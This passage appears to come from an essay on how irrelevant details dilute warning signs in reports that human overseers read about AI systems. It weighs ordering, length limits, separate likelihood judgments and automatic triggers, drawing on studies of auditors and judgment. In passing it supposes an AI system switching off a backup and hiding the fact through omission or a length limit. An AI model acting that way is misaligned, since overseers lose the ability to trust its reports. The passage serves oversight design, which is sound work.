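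An auditor could also reasonably see some of the supposedly irrelevant facts as warning signs, including the retirement of the head of internal audit and pay cuts linked to the budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT filtered out useless facts or just made everyone more suspicious. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checking which facts ChatGPT kept in its answers and giving some auditors the same filtered facts without its opinion.

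### Rules for reports

Organisations could also change the reports themselves. Nobody seems to have tested these four rules on reports about AI systems, so the table shows what evidence from other tasks suggests.

| Rule | If the key fact loses weight | If the reader overlooks it | If the reader runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put important facts first | Little help | Helps | Helps |
| Limit the length | Helps if the cuts remove irrelevant facts | Helps if the key fact survives | Helps |
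| Judge each fact separately | Helps most if a formula combines the judgments | Helps | Makes it worse |
| Investigate whenever a certain fact appears | Helps | Helps if software does the checking | Helps |

### Important facts first

An overseer who reads only the first paragraph will still learn about the backup if it comes first. Putting an important fact first makes sense when readers might overlook it, but does little to stop the fact from losing weight. In the drug experiments, listing the minor side effects before or after the serious ones made no significant difference. Fanning's plain list of lawsuits began with the serious one, and the minor lawsuits still seemed to make prospective investors less worried.

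The rule also depends on the writer's judgment. A system that classifies switching off a backup as routine will mention it on page five. Readers who trust the order may stop before that page, so they could be more likely to miss the fact than if the report were in no particular order.

### A limit on length

A page limit saves time and makes facts easier to find, but it prevents dilution only if the writer meets it by cutting irrelevant material. Even a single page has room for the three neutral details that lowered the judgment from 0.70 to 0.61 in the averaging example.

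The greater danger is that a summary will drop the decisive fact. In the earlier example of the overseer, padding changed the decision only when the fact's likelihood ratio was between about 12 and 26. Suppose a summary removes all the padding but drops the decisive fact 10% of the time. The overseer would then investigate 90 of every 100 reports with a fact in that range, instead of none, but only 90 of every 100 reports with a stronger fact, instead of all of them. The summary would improve decisions about borderline warnings but worsen decisions about the clearest ones, unless it was much less likely to drop those.

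The same problem would arise if an AI model filtered the report. Keeping the full record available helps only if someone has a reason to open it, and a summary that omits the key fact doesn't give them one. A second model could compare the summary with the record and list any alarming facts the summary left out, though it might miss the same ones as the first model.

A strict limit also gives a system an excuse for leaving things out. An overseer who later learns about the backup can't easily tell whether the system hid it or had no room to mention it.

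### Separate judgments before an overall one

Under the third rule, the overseer would record what each fact suggests before deciding about the system as a whole. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* examines a related method, starting from the observation that people underuse good evidence when they see it together with weak evidence. In two of its studies, 337 students in total estimated diamond prices or cars' fuel economy. Some saw all the information about an item at once, while others saw it one piece at a time and adjusted their estimates as they went.

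Eilifsen and colleagues' second experiment suggests that making an early estimate might protect people from dilution. They took their irrelevant facts from Hoffman and Patton's study, in which irrelevant information had lowered auditors' estimates of fraud. The same kind of material had almost no effect on the estimates of auditors who had already made one from the warning signs alone. However, Wood's seniors without a checklist also ignored some of these facts, even though they read them mixed in with the rest of the case. A proper test would give similar auditors the same facts, either after a first estimate or mixed in with the rest of the case.

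Committing first doesn't fully protect a judgment either. Shanteau's participants gave a probability after two white beads and still lowered it after seeing the neutral pairs. The overseer could avoid this by giving each fact a likelihood ratio and using a formula to multiply them. The backup would get 20 and every irrelevant fact would get 1, so the product would stay at 20.

This works only if people give irrelevant facts a ratio of exactly 1. If the report contains 30 such facts and the overseer gives each a ratio of 0.95 because it sounds faintly reassuring, the product falls to about 4. With 2% of systems faulty, the probability of a fault then drops from 29% to 8%, which is worse than the dilution the formula was meant to prevent. An explicit option for "no bearing on this question" would make these errors less likely.

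The formula can also overstate the evidence when two facts describe the same event. An overseer might read in the report that the system switched off the backup and that last night's backup file is missing. Giving each fact a ratio of 20 would raise the probability of a fault to 89%, although the second should add almost nothing to the first. Other facts matter only in combination, such as a switched-off backup followed by a large deletion, and an overseer who judges them one by one may give both too little weight.

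An easier way to keep facts separate is to show two versions side by side. Weaver and Garcia asked law professors to judge candidates for academic jobs. Adding publications in middling journals to one in a better journal made a candidate look worse when the professors saw only that candidate, but better when they could compare two. In another of their studies, each extra mildly favourable item lowered the rating of a package seen alone and raised it in a comparison. An overseer could therefore read the full report beside a short list of its alarming facts. If the overseer then adds up the evidence instead of averaging it, the irrelevant material should contribute nothing. However, these experiments used mildly favourable items rather than irrelevant ones, and someone would still have to choose the facts for the short list.

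### Acting on a single fact

The fourth rule is to act on certain facts without making an overall judgment. A company could decide in advance to investigate whenever a system switches off a backup, whatever else the report contains. Irrelevant details can't weaken that response because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. If software checks the system's activity log, nobody has to find time to read the report or notice the fact in it.

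This reasoning is the main argument for such triggers, but some indirect evidence also supports them. A failed test is a kind of trigger, and the programmers who missed most of the hidden defects in a coding agent's work readily dealt with defects that made a test fail.

The trigger would also produce false alarms. Suppose that 40% of faulty systems and 2% of sound ones switch off the backup, which gives the likelihood ratio of 20 used earlier. If 200 of 10,000 reports come from faulty systems, the trigger would start 276 investigations and find 80 of the 200 faults. That may be worthwhile, but with ten such triggers, each set off independently by 2% of sound systems, about 18% of sound systems would set off at least one. The company would have nearly 1,800 false alarms to investigate, and staff who repeatedly find nothing may start closing cases without looking.

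Triggers therefore suit facts that are rare in sound systems and serious enough to justify risking a wasted investigation. They should also use records that the system can't edit, because a trigger that checks only the system's own report won't fire if the report omits the fact. The other 120 faulty systems in the example never touched the backup, so the overseer still has to read their reports and judge them as a whole.
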